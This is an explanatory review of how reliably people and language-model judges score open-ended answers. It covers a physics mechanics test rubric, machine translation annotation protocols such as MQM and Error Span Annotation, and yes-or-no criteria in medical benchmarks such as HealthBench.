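Caballero and colleagues conclude that an untrained grader can score the test reliably with the rubric. But the questions had also changed since the CUE. According to Wilcox and colleagues, the group had trouble with the CUE and the unfinished quantum test, so it wrote the mechanics questions to leave less ambiguity in scoring. The differential-equation question asks for one equation, whereas the CUE asks students to name a method and explain why they chose it.

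The question about the potential energy map is narrower still. Students say which of six labelled locations is a stable equilibrium, explain their choice, and rank the locations by the size of the gradient. Only "B" earns the first point. A reasonable explanation earns another, which the grader has to judge, but students who chose the wrong location get no point for their explanation, however good it is. Students who leave one location out of an otherwise correct ranking get half a point.

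Interviews helped to narrow the questions further. In the first round, no student could answer the question about Taylor series, which approximate a function by a sum of simpler terms. The researchers wanted students to explain why the approximation needs a small quantity, but nobody had ever asked these students to think about that. They reworded the question before interviewing more students. Clearer questions lead to fewer answers that miss the point, which are often hard to grade with a rubric.

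Colorado thus changed the questions and the rubric together. The published studies don't test mastery scoring on questions as open as those in the quantum test, or a CUE-style rubric on the mechanics questions, so we can't tell from them how much each change contributed.

The rubric must have contributed something, because even a narrow question can produce a wide range of answers. One asks for an integral giving the mass of a thin cylindrical shell whose density varies over its surface. Caballero and Pollock counted more than 40 different responses. They did not try to list them all. The rubric has graders check the parts of the integral separately:

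- It must run over φ and z, and use the area from the previous part of the question.
- The limits must be 0 to 2π for φ, and must cover the full height of the shell for z.
- The density must appear in it.

A two-dimensional integral with wrong limits or a missing factor loses half a point for the error, up to a maximum of 1 out of 2. Students who integrate over half the shell and double the result get 1.75, although doubling only works if the two halves have the same mass. A one- or three-dimensional integral gets 0. Graders reached a kappa of 0.78 on this question, well above the kappa for some questions that look simpler.

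There is less evidence about graders than about answers, because the whole-test result rests on a single untrained person. A hundred tests give a good picture of that grader's habits but very little information about anyone else's. The spread of 2.7% describes how the difference between the graders varied from student to student, so it can't show how a second untrained grader would have done.

Neither paper describes how much physics the untrained graders knew. The rubric prints one form of the answer and adds "or an equivalent form". A physics professor can see at a glance that mx″ + cx² = k/(10 − x) is correct, but a lay grader who could not rearrange the equation might mark it wrong because its signs don't match the printed version. If the graders knew mechanics, the results support the use of the rubric by people who know mechanics, but its use by lay graders remains untested.

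A later study suggests that less experienced graders still benefit from practice. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks*, Beckman, Burke and colleagues (2024) followed a team of undergraduates as they gained training and experience. The undergraduates could reach and maintain substantial agreement with an instructor, especially when they had both proper training and a good rubric.

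### What mastery scoring gives up

CCMI scoring ignores students' working, which could make the scores meaningless even if they are reliable. To check, the Colorado group compared the scores with students' average marks on their course exams. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. This is reasonable evidence that the final answers contain much of the information an instructor wants about overall performance. But the evidence comes from Colorado courses, and it doesn't show that a low mark on one question means the student lacks that particular skill.

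The scoring is strict. The average over 462 students was 49%, and five first-year graduate students at Colorado averaged only 74.5%. On the differential-equation question, a student who wrote the right kind of equation but got both signs and both distances wrong would get 0, although this had not happened in the 123 answers scored by 2014. Strictness matters less here than in an exam because the scores don't affect students' grades. When an instructor compares two classes, using the same rules for both matters much more than being generous.

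Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on final answers hides the process behind them and makes it harder to judge how common a difficulty is. They argue that the gains in "speed, accuracy, and adoption" justify these drawbacks. Few people outside physics education research had wanted to train to grade the CUE. By 2016 the group had CCMI results from 218 students in eleven courses at nine other institutions. That shows some adoption, though the paper doesn't report how many of those instructors graded the tests themselves. Wilcox and colleagues mention that the group still offered to help grade all its tests.

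They also argue that the score rubric keeps some of the diagnosis, since it lists the most common wrong answers as partly correct. For example, an instructor who records which deductions apply will know how many students got a sign wrong. But that information is lost if the instructor writes down only the total. Even when the deductions are recorded, the answers that get 0 all go under one heading, and on the differential-equation question those are the answers that most need diagnosing.

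### The unfinished difficulties rubric

The Colorado researchers do not appear to have completed the difficulties rubric or published a test of whether two coders using it agree. In 2013, Caballero and Pollock promised results from the coding scheme in a future paper. In 2014, Doughty and Caballero presented the categories for the differential-equation question and promised a longer publication. Caballero and colleagues still described the rubric as in development in 2016. The CCMI's page on PhysPort has a spreadsheet for scoring and analysis but no mention of a difficulties rubric.

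So there is no kappa for the diagnoses, as there is for the scores (0.95 and 0.67), and there are no figures for how often each difficulty occurred. Doughty and Caballero do report that students frequently used the same distance for both forces, even when they had drawn a diagram with the objects in the right places. They also found that some students could write the forces correctly but could not turn them into a differential equation.

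Doughty and Caballero were careful about how much to infer from an answer. Some students wrote only a final expression, which left little evidence of their reasoning. The "sign" category is deliberately broad because a missing minus sign might mean a student worked out the direction wrongly, worked it out correctly but wrote it down wrongly, or never thought about direction. The researchers said they would need more written answers and targeted interviews to tell these apart.

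Interviews on another topic justified this caution. Turnbull, Doughty and Caballero (2016), in *A Cross-sectional Study of Students’ Use of Mathematics*, watched pairs of students at different levels decompose vectors. Introductory students sometimes ignored the sign of a component, while more advanced students were much more thorough. Both groups made sign errors, but their reasoning differed. A coder with only the written answers would have put all these errors in one category, and a teacher who relied on that category would have given some students the wrong help.

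The group also studied written answers to the CCMI's own vector question. In *Student Ideas around Vector Decomposition in the Upper Division*, Turnbull, Doughty and colleagues (2015) categorised 463 responses twice, once by the final expression and once by the approach the student took. The comparison suggested that some approaches were more productive than others. Mastery scoring could not have revealed this because it does not record the approach. However, Caballero and colleagues say that results from grading the vector question, one of the two on which their graders agreed least, informed the study.

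Similarly, more than half of the students got 0 on the Taylor series question, so the researchers knew where to look but not what was wrong. Wilcox and colleagues report that students often struggled with when to use a Taylor series as well as how. In follow-up work, over 80% of students used the right tool on exam questions, but nearly all of those questions named it. In interviews without that prompt, half or more had trouble thinking of it, a problem that exam scores alone would not have revealed.

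Those last figures come from Caballero, Wilcox and colleagues (2014), in *Unpacking Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-division Physics*, which also explains why the group was becoming dissatisfied with catalogues of errors. Its lists of difficulties had helped instructors design activities, but they "lack coherence", with findings from one topic unconnected to findings from the next. The group therefore developed a framework called ACER, which sorts difficulties by the part of the solution where they occur:

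- Activation is choosing the mathematical tool.
- Construction is translating the physical situation into mathematics.
- Execution is carrying out the mathematics.
- Reflection is checking whether the result makes sense.

The student who wrote two correct forces and no equation would presumably have difficulty with construction, as would many students in other courses. In one set of interviews, only three of eight students could write the charge density of a charged line using delta functions, which describe charge concentrated at a point or along a line. All eight could interpret the expression when they saw it. Errors in carrying out the mathematics were rarely the main obstacle in any of the three topics the group had studied with the framework. Findings like these can link a difficulty in mechanics with one in electrostatics, which separate lists for each question could not do.

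ACER does not cover every error. For instance, some students believe that the magnetic field must be zero wherever a loop encloses no current, and this misconception about the physics fits none of the four parts. The group designed the framework for long calculations and had not used it on purely conceptual questions. Two years later, the group said it was still working on the difficulties rubric, so ACER had not simply replaced it.

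The Colorado researchers have since made the CCMI even easier to score. In *Preliminary Results of Validating a New Closed-Format Instrument*, Freeman, Wilcox and Pollock describe a version in which students choose from listed options and a computer grades their answers. They accept learning less about students' thinking from each question so that they can give the test online to far larger groups.

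## Translation evaluation with and without error categories

Machine translation evaluators also began separating scores from error diagnosis, independently of the physicists. The best systems are now so close in quality that inconsistent grading can change their ranking. For years, researchers alternated between asking people for one overall score and asking experts for a full list of errors. In 2024, researchers proposed a method in between, in which graders mark errors without categorizing them and then give a score.

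Translation researchers call graders annotators. A segment is the piece of text an annotator judges at one time, usually a sentence or paragraph.

### One sentence under three protocols

Suppose a system translates the German sentence "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" ("The dog ran outside") as "The dog walked inside".

Under Direct Assessment, the annotator compares the two sentences and gives a score from 0 to 100. One annotator might give 20 because the translation has the dog going the wrong way, while another might give 45 because the English is good and the translation still describes a moving dog. Because they record only the number, nobody else can see why their scores differ. Later versions describe some points on the scale, with phrases such as "most meaning preserved", to make scores more consistent between annotators.

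Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) began as a method of diagnosis. An expert highlights each error, picks a category from a list and decides whether the error is major or minor. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. Here "inside" is a major mistranslation and "walked" a minor one. The usual way of turning these marks into a score comes from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*:

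penalty = 5 × (number of major errors) + 1 × (number of minor errors)

The example gets 5 + 1 = 6 penalty points. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished between systems. They made exceptions for minor punctuation errors, which add only 0.1 points, and for segments too garbled to analyse, which get 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the maximum penalty.

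MQM therefore attaches points to an error taxonomy, much as the electrostatics rubric did, but apart from the two exceptions, the points depend only on severity. If one expert calls "walked" a mistranslation and another calls it awkward style, both deduct 1 point. If they disagree about whether it is minor or major, the total penalty changes from 6 to 10. The annotator still has to choose a category for every error.

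*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name (ESA) that drops error categories. In "The dog walked inside", the annotator marks "inside" as a major error and "walked" as a minor one, then uses a slider to score the translation from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. The tutorial for new annotators uses the same German sentence and tells them to give 80 to "The dog walked outside" and 20 to "The dog stayed inside", so "The dog walked inside" would presumably get about 20 as well.

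| Protocol | What the annotator records | Result for "The dog walked inside" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Assessment | A score | Perhaps 20 out of 100 |
| MQM | "inside": mistranslation, major; "walked": mistranslation, minor | 6 penalty points |
| ESA | "inside": major; "walked": minor; then a score | Perhaps 20 out of 100 |

The marks in ESA do not determine the score. One tutorial example is a translation that reads very unnaturally but has no single wrong word. Annotators are supposed to mark nothing and score it about 70. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that ESA gives developers no breakdown of error types, and say its goal is "evaluation and not diagnosis".

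### Crowd workers and professional translators

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main yearly comparison of systems. In 2020, crowd workers graded translations into English, and a mix of researchers and translators graded translations out of English, all using Direct Assessment. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to regrade ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs. Human translators had produced some of the sets.

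WMT's scores correlated poorly with the professionals' MQM scores for English to German, and negatively for Chinese to English. In the Chinese comparison, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only the other human translation. WMT had asked the crowd workers to compare each translation with an English reference translation, so they had not read the Chinese.

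Two further comparisons by Freitag and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from using professional translators rather than from MQM. A separate group of professional translators scored each segment from 0 to 6 without marking any errors, and crowd workers used the same scale. The professionals' scores ranked the systems much as MQM did, with every human translation above the machine systems. The crowd workers' scores produced a different ranking, which for Chinese to English put a machine system first and one of the human translations seventh.

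Professionals ranked systems similarly with and without an error taxonomy. Rankings from the same simple scale differed depending on who used it. The two professional methods agreed much less on individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues considered plain professional scores good enough for a yearly comparison, and recommended MQM for distinguishing systems of nearly equal quality.

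### The ESA experiment

Kocmi and colleagues estimate that grading a segment with MQM can cost up to ten times as much as with Direct Assessment, and for some languages there are no trained experts to hire. Kocmi's team tested whether people without MQM training could produce equally good rankings with ESA.

They used 13 sets of English–German translations from WMT's 2023 comparison, 12 by machines and one by a human. Each set covered the same 207 segments. They hired 28 native German speakers in three groups:

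- Eight bilingual speakers used ESA.
- Ten translators from a different supplier also used ESA.
- Ten professionals with MQM experience used MQM.

The reference was the set of MQM marks that another group of experts had made for WMT in 2023. Thirteen sets of translations form 78 pairs, and for each pair the researchers checked whether the new scores put the same set ahead as the reference did. ESA matched the reference on 74 of the 78 pairs (94.9%), the same share as the new MQM group. WMT's own Direct Assessment scores from 2023 did clearly worse.

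| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked as in the reference | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Time per paragraph (average of annotators' medians) | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Different annotators, Pearson correlation | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Different annotators, Kendall correlation | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Same annotators two months later, Pearson correlation | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same annotators two months later, Kendall correlation | 0.15 | 0.21 |

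Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Kendall correlation measures how often they put two segments in the same order. MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage and took longer per paragraph, so grading a paragraph with MQM cost nearly three times as much.

The correlations between different annotators are less convincing than they look. The researchers compared two new ESA groups that had worked under the same conditions, but they compared the new MQM group with the 2023 experts, who had used a different interface and seen the translations in a different order. The 2023 experts had also marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new MQM group marked 0.53. The two ESA groups differed much less, marking 0.45 and 1.00. When one group marks several errors in a segment and the other usually marks none, their scores will not correlate well, whether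 or not annotators have to choose error categories.

The repeat test is a fairer comparison because the same people graded the same documents in the same interface two months apart. ESA did better on the Pearson correlation and MQM on the Kendall correlation, although the paper describes ESA as higher on every measure. ESA annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with their own earlier scores, lower than the 0.48 between the two ESA groups. People should agree with themselves at least as well as with others, so these figures are probably noisy. The experiment supports ESA as a cheaper way to get the same ranking of systems, but provides weaker evidence that ESA is more consistent on individual segments.

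The ESA annotators were bilinguals and translators who had to complete a tutorial correctly before starting. They were untrained only in that nobody had taught them the MQM categories, so the ESA results do not show that anyone can do the scoring.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found that the choice of annotators can matter more than the protocol. They repeated WMT's ESA grading of English–Russian translations with in-house evaluators, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but did not need a degree in translation. These evaluators marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's annotators, and spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each translation, compared with 34 seconds. WMT's ESA scores separated eight sets of translations into only two groups of clearly different quality, while the in-house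 evaluators' scores separated them into six.

Popov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the annotators. But they also added examples of major and minor errors to the guidelines and showed eight translations of a segment together, and the extra time may have mattered more than the annotators' skill. Two groups of annotators using nearly the same guidelines differed fivefold in how many errors they marked, a larger gap than Kocmi and colleagues found between ESA and their own MQM group.

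### Agreement on what kind of error it is

Kocmi and colleagues also checked how often MQM annotators marked the same errors in the same way. They counted two marks as the same error if they overlapped by even one character.

| Requirement for a match | Different annotators | Same annotator, two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping marks | 50.2% | 29.3% |
| Same severity | 23.7% | 16.9% |
| Same category | 24.1% | 18.9% |
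| Same severity and category | 10.0% | 11.6% |

The 50.2% is higher than the 29.3% because the 2023 experts marked so many errors that most other marks were likely to overlap with one of theirs. Only 10% of errors matched on both severity and category. Even annotators looking at their own earlier work reached 11.6%.

Categories account for only part of this. Where marks from different annotators overlapped, about half had the same category and about half had the same severity, even though there were only two severities. Both groups rated roughly two-thirds of errors as minor, so severities assigned at random in those proportions would have matched more than half the time. ESA drops the categories but keeps the severities, so it removes only one of two unreliable judgments. It probably helps more that the ESA score is not calculated from either of them.

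Annotators can also give similar total scores but attribute them to different kinds of errors. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, two of the six professionals gave almost the same average penalty, 1.79 and 1.76 points per segment. The first assigned 0.82 of those points to accuracy errors and the second 1.21. The first also gave about twice as many points as the second for errors outside accuracy and fluency, partly because the second hardly ever used the category for awkward style. The two graded different mixes of documents, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a developer who relied on the first annotator would have worried less about accuracy and more about style than one who relied on the second.

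Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, give the most detailed figures for individual categories. They compared three rounds of human MQM annotation from WMT's 2023 data, then had four language models annotate the same translations: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The figures below are F1 scores. If two annotators mark the same number of errors, an F1 of 0.51 means about half of each one's marks overlap with the other's. Two marks agree on category or severity only if they overlap and have the same label.

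| Type of error | Between humans | Between models and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, regardless of label | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |
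| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Inconsistent terminology | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Mistranslation is the most common specific category and has the highest agreement. All four models came close to the human figure for it, and GPT-OSS-120B equalled it. For many of the rare categories, agreement was near zero even among the professionals. When a few errors are scattered through hundreds of long segments, annotators get little practice and have many chances to miss one, so these figures reflect attention as much as the definitions. Agreement can also be low for common categories. Humans reached just 0.19 on awkward style, which is among the most common, compared with 0.36 on omissions, which are less common. Judging awkwardness is a matter of taste, while an annotator can check an omission against the source text.

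Agreement was even lower on a larger private collection covering 70 language pairs, where human annotators reached 0.36 for any overlapping error and 0.29 for mistranslation. For some pairs, such as English to Hindi, the human MQM scores agreed no better than chance.

A shorter list of categories might help. The core version of MQM has 36 subcategories, and Popov and colleagues point out that several have overlapping definitions, such as "Date format" and "Date/time". They cut the list to ten categories plus "other", and merged terminology errors into mistranslation because annotators could not agree on what counts as a term. Only one annotator graded each segment with the shorter list, so they have not shown that it works better.

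Thirteen professional translators using the new protocol gave separate scores for accuracy and fluency. A commercial system, Dubformer, got 83.7 for accuracy and 84.1 for fluency, while the human translation got 80.8 and 87.1. Both average about 84, so a single score would have hidden from developers that the machine was more faithful to the source and the human wrote better Russian. This is only one human translation in one language pair, but the result is useful and didn't require fine-grained error categories.

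### How well language models give ESA scores

Almaghout and colleagues also tested the four models on ESA, using human annotations from WMT's 2025 comparison. These covered 14 language pairs and five kinds of text, in 44 combinations. Agreement among the human annotators rarely reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The models usually agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with one another. For Gemini, agreement was significantly lower in 20 of the 44 combinations and significantly higher in 8. For the other models, it was significantly lower in 23 to 32 combinations and significantly higher in 3 to 6.

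On MQM scores for the 70 language pairs, Gemini did better than the human baseline in 25 pairs and worse in 7. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that humans compare better with the models on ESA because the method is simpler and annotators enter the score themselves. That explanation fits the results of Kocmi and colleagues, but it remains a guess because the two collections differ in languages, texts and annotators. Dropping the categories does not seem to have helped human annotators find the same errors as one another. Their marks overlapped with an F1 of 0.45 in the ESA data and 0.51 in the 2023 MQM data.

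The models failed most clearly on translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions said to give 0 to any translation in the wrong variety of a language. The human annotators did so, and their alpha was above 0.90. All the models had the same instruction but usually gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, and their agreement with the humans was worse than chance. The humans' high alpha is due in large part to the rule, because a grader who notices the wrong variety has no further judgment to make, and with so many scores of 0, agreement on the other translations affects alpha less.

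These results apply to four models, which received a single prompt without graded examples. Three ran with reasoning switched off or set low. Stronger models might well do better, though they would still be compared with human annotators who often disagree.

### Marking errors before giving a score

ESA annotators mark errors before scoring because Kocmi and colleagues expected this to make scores more stable. Someone who has just highlighted two major errors is less likely to give a translation 90 because it reads smoothly. The experiment did not test this directly, because no group used Direct Assessment under the same conditions. The older Direct Assessment scores ranked the systems less well, but they came from different annotators. The professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study ranked systems well without marking errors. Marking errors may therefore matter most for less experienced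 annotators, or for scores on individual segments.

There is better evidence on whether to calculate scores from the marks. Kocmi and colleagues applied the MQM formula to the ESA marks and compared the results with the scores the same annotators gave directly. The direct scores had a higher Kendall correlation with the 2023 expert scores in both groups, at 0.227 against 0.170 for the bilinguals and 0.250 against 0.236 for the translators. The calculated scores also ranked the systems less accurately. This is surprising because the experts' scores came from the same formula, which should have favoured the calculated scores.

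The choice of weights was not the problem. When the researchers looked for the weights that best matched the annotators' direct scores, they found that a major error should cost 4.8 times as much as a minor one, almost exactly the usual 5. Adding up errors has other drawbacks:

- The penalty grows with length. If a text with two major errors appears twice in a row, the penalty rises from 10 to 20, although the quality is the same.
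- Annotators sometimes mark one mistake in several places. In one German example, a wrong verb also made the auxiliary verb wrong, and the annotator marked both.
- Some faults have no obvious place to mark, as in the tutorial's unnatural translation.

Deducting a fixed number of points is easier when the answer is a one-line equation, as in the score rubric for the mechanics test, because the equation can be wrong in only a few ways.

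Annotators may also notice errors that they do not mark. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, turning "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" into "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators marked the damage in 56% of cases, but gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in 86%. MQM annotators marked it in 76% of cases, and their scores, which are calculated only from marked errors, were lower in 78%.

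Later work has tried to improve both steps. In contrastive ESA, an annotator sees several translations of a document side by side, marks the errors in each and scores them all. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with professional translators on English–Japanese translations. It also replaced the free slider with steps of five points and described each range in practical terms. For example, 45 to 60 means the translation is usable only after substantial revision.

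Even with one translation on the screen, the new scale and clearer guidelines reduced the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 15.9 points with ordinary ESA to 13.4, although each segment took slightly longer. In a larger trial, showing three translations at a time instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between annotators from 20.0 to 17.0 points. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside it, which is too little to matter if the combinations are random.

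The number of errors marked per segment fell from 1.9 to 1.5, although Zouhar and colleagues had expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help annotators find mistakes in the others. The scores still became more consistent, so a change that improves scoring can leave fewer recorded errors for diagnosis.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators a finished set of MQM error marks to correct. The marks were the translator's own, a colleague's or a program's. Translators who checked their own marks kept more than 80% of them and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German, so they had evidently missed many errors the first time. A second pass also improved agreement. For English–German, two translators agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equal,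 57% of the time after one pass and up to 66% of the time after both sets of marks had a second pass.

Existing marks can mislead people, too. Riley and colleagues planted false major errors on words that no human had marked. The annotators deleted most of them but left 13% unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German, and one annotator kept 79%. Less experienced graders, whom the study did not include, might trust such marks even more.

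WMT has largely stopped relying on error categories for its main comparison. WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA for that year's human grading. It also runs a contest for programs that detect translation errors. Entrants may name a category for each error, but the category doesn't affect their results.

These findings suggest that people scoring open-ended answers should look for errors without having to name them, then give the score themselves instead of leaving it to a formula. Someone else could name the errors later, since the ESA marks show where they are. Kocmi and colleagues mention this possibility but did not try it. A trained coder who read only the marked passages would miss any errors the scorers left unmarked. In the attention checks, annotators left 44% of the damaged passages unmarked, even though they lowered their scores for most of those translations.

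## Medical answers graded against yes-or-no criteria

Translation annotators ranked systems more accurately when they gave scores directly than when a formula added up the errors they had marked. Medical benchmarks for language models nevertheless use a formula. Experts write criteria for each question, a grader decides whether an answer meets each one without having to judge the answer as a whole, and the formula turns those decisions into a score.

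A prominent example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that 262 physicians contributed to it over 11 months. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for pancreatic cancer in *PanCanBench*, which has 3,130 criteria for 282 questions that patients and relatives had asked the help line of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a nonprofit.

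### One question and its score

Suppose someone asks, "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure and my back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective, and the two drugs together can harm the kidneys. A model replies: "Ibuprofen can stop lisinopril from working as well, so try paracetamol first. If that doesn't help, it's fine to take ibuprofen every day."

The criteria below are invented, but they follow the usual form.

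| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| States that taking both drugs can harm the kidneys | 7 | No | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen | 5 | No | 0 |
| States that daily ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril | −8 | Yes | −8 |

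The last criterion is negative, so an answer loses points by meeting it. The score is the sum of the points earned, divided by the sum of all the positive points:

score = (8 + 5 − 8) / (8 + 7 + 5 + 5) = 5/25 = 20%

Without its last sentence, the reply would get 13/25, or 52%. A reply consisting only of that sentence would get −32%.

A much shorter reply, "Paracetamol would be a good alternative", also gets 5/25. It is incomplete but harmless, while the longer reply gives dangerous advice. A developer who saw only the two scores of 20% could not tell which model gave the dangerous advice.

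### Criteria for graders without training

Zhao and colleagues wanted criteria that "even a pre-med undergraduate student could apply" without expert judgement. Each criterion is a full sentence that adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and graders avoid partial credit where they can. The Colorado physicists had a similar aim for their mechanics test but wrote for physics faculty.

Two oncology fellows, doctors training to specialise in cancer, separately wrote criteria for each question. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 then graded the same answers using each fellow's list. If their scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a language model reworded the criteria. It also merged the two lists, and a third fellow decided which criteria to keep and how many points each was worth.

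One of the original criteria consisted only of the statement that high-dose vitamin C has no proven benefit in pancreatic or any other cancer. For the same answer, one AI grader gave 0 out of 10 because the answer did not mention that the evidence was inconclusive, while the other gave 10 because the answer did not support using vitamin C. The fellow had stated a fact without specifying what an answer had to do with it. The new version begins "The response should explicitly state that", so an answer must include the fact to meet the criterion.

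Some ambiguities remained. Another criterion for the vitamin C question gives 5 points if a reader can identify every study the answer refers to. If an answer refers to no studies, one grader could give 5 points because it contains no unidentifiable study, while another could give 0.

Disagreement between AI graders can reveal unclear wording, but resolving the disagreement does not necessarily bring the graders closer to experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric that five AI judges disagreed about most. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, while their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement improved. A judge can settle on a reading of a vague criterion that the physician did not intend. In PanCanBench, the third fellow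 had a chance to catch such mistakes.

Scores also depend on who writes the criteria. When GPT-5 wrote them from the same guidelines, scores rose by an average of 17.9 points, although 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking. A score of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rubric was used.

### How often physicians agree

OpenAI checked its HealthBench judge, GPT-4.1, against physicians. In the published data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most cases have two verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. The physicians were experts, but the paper does not mention any training on the rubric.

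In the published verdicts, physicians were unanimous on 77.5% of cases. This is above OpenAI's range, so that range may describe a stricter measure than percent agreement. But 77% of all verdicts were "met", so physicians would often have agreed by chance. Treating each case as a pair of verdicts gives an expected chance agreement of 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, and a kappa of (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

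GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet". If two graders mark the same share of criteria as met, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2, so 0.709 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a different judge, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for the physicians themselves. Both models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, though neither level of agreement was high.

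These figures cover only 34 general criteria that HealthBench reuses across conversations. Most of its criteria are specific to one conversation, and agreement on those could be higher or lower.

For PanCanBench, Zhao and colleagues had two oncology fellows independently grade 40 answers, one per question, against 424 question-specific criteria. The fellows' kappa with each other was 0.518, and GPT-5's average kappa with them was 0.528. The fellows were experts, but Zhao and colleagues do not describe any training on the rubric or say whether the fellows had helped write it. They did not test any undergraduates.

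The fellows also had an F1 of 0.855. If this is the F1 for "met" and both fellows marked about the same number of criteria as met, they each marked about 70% as met and disagreed on about 20%. With the same rate of disagreement and an even split between met and unmet, kappa would still be only about 0.59, so the low kappa is not mainly due to lopsided marks.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, found almost the same agreement, with a kappa of 0.512 between two physicians on 911 criteria. The physicians' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, on a scale where 1 is full marks. On the Colorado mechanics test, a trained and an untrained grader differed by only 3.5% of the total. Disagreements are less likely to cancel out in a medical answer with a dozen criteria, especially when one criterion is worth ten times as much as another. They can still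 cancel out in an average over thousands of conversations, provided that the graders aren't all too strict or all too lenient.

Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagree. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Another 15.8% came from some criteria being easier to meet than others. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion explained much of it.

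The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, but no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. This fits the Colorado group's experience that questions need as much work as rubrics, although this lack of clarity explained only about 3% of the variation.

Training physicians on the rubric might help even though they are about equally strict, because two equally strict physicians can still read a criterion differently for a particular answer. The HealthBench data do not compare trained and untrained physicians.

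### Exam answers, professional reports and coding records

Agreement is much higher on some other benchmarks with yes-or-no criteria. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The language model Sabiá-4 turned each official answer into a list of equally weighted criteria. For a question about the role of the molecule ATP in muscle contraction, the three criteria are stating that ATP supplies energy, mentioning that cross-bridges detach, and naming the proteins actin and myosin. An answer that meets two of them gets 6.67 out of 10.

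Two human reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82 on 200 verdicts. Sabiá-4, which was also the judge, had a kappa of 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other. Its most common mistake was accepting a criterion that the humans had rejected. Santos and colleagues do not report whether the reviewers were subject experts or were trained on the rubric. The 200 verdicts cover only 11 exam items, so the sample is narrow.

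The researchers revised Sabiá-4's instructions over several rounds by studying where its verdicts differed from human ones, much as a new grader learns during calibration. In PanCanBench, GPT-5 received only general instructions, the question, the answer and the criteria. It still agreed with the humans as much as they agreed with each other, while Sabiá-4 did not. This is because the oncology fellows agreed with each other much less than the Brazilian reviewers did, so GPT-5 had a lower level of agreement to match.

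*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains long business and science tasks, such as writing an investment memo. The professionals recruited for it first had to pass a test of their subject knowledge and their understanding of the grading task. Two other professionals with the same expertise later regraded 1,127 answer-criterion pairs, and agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders.

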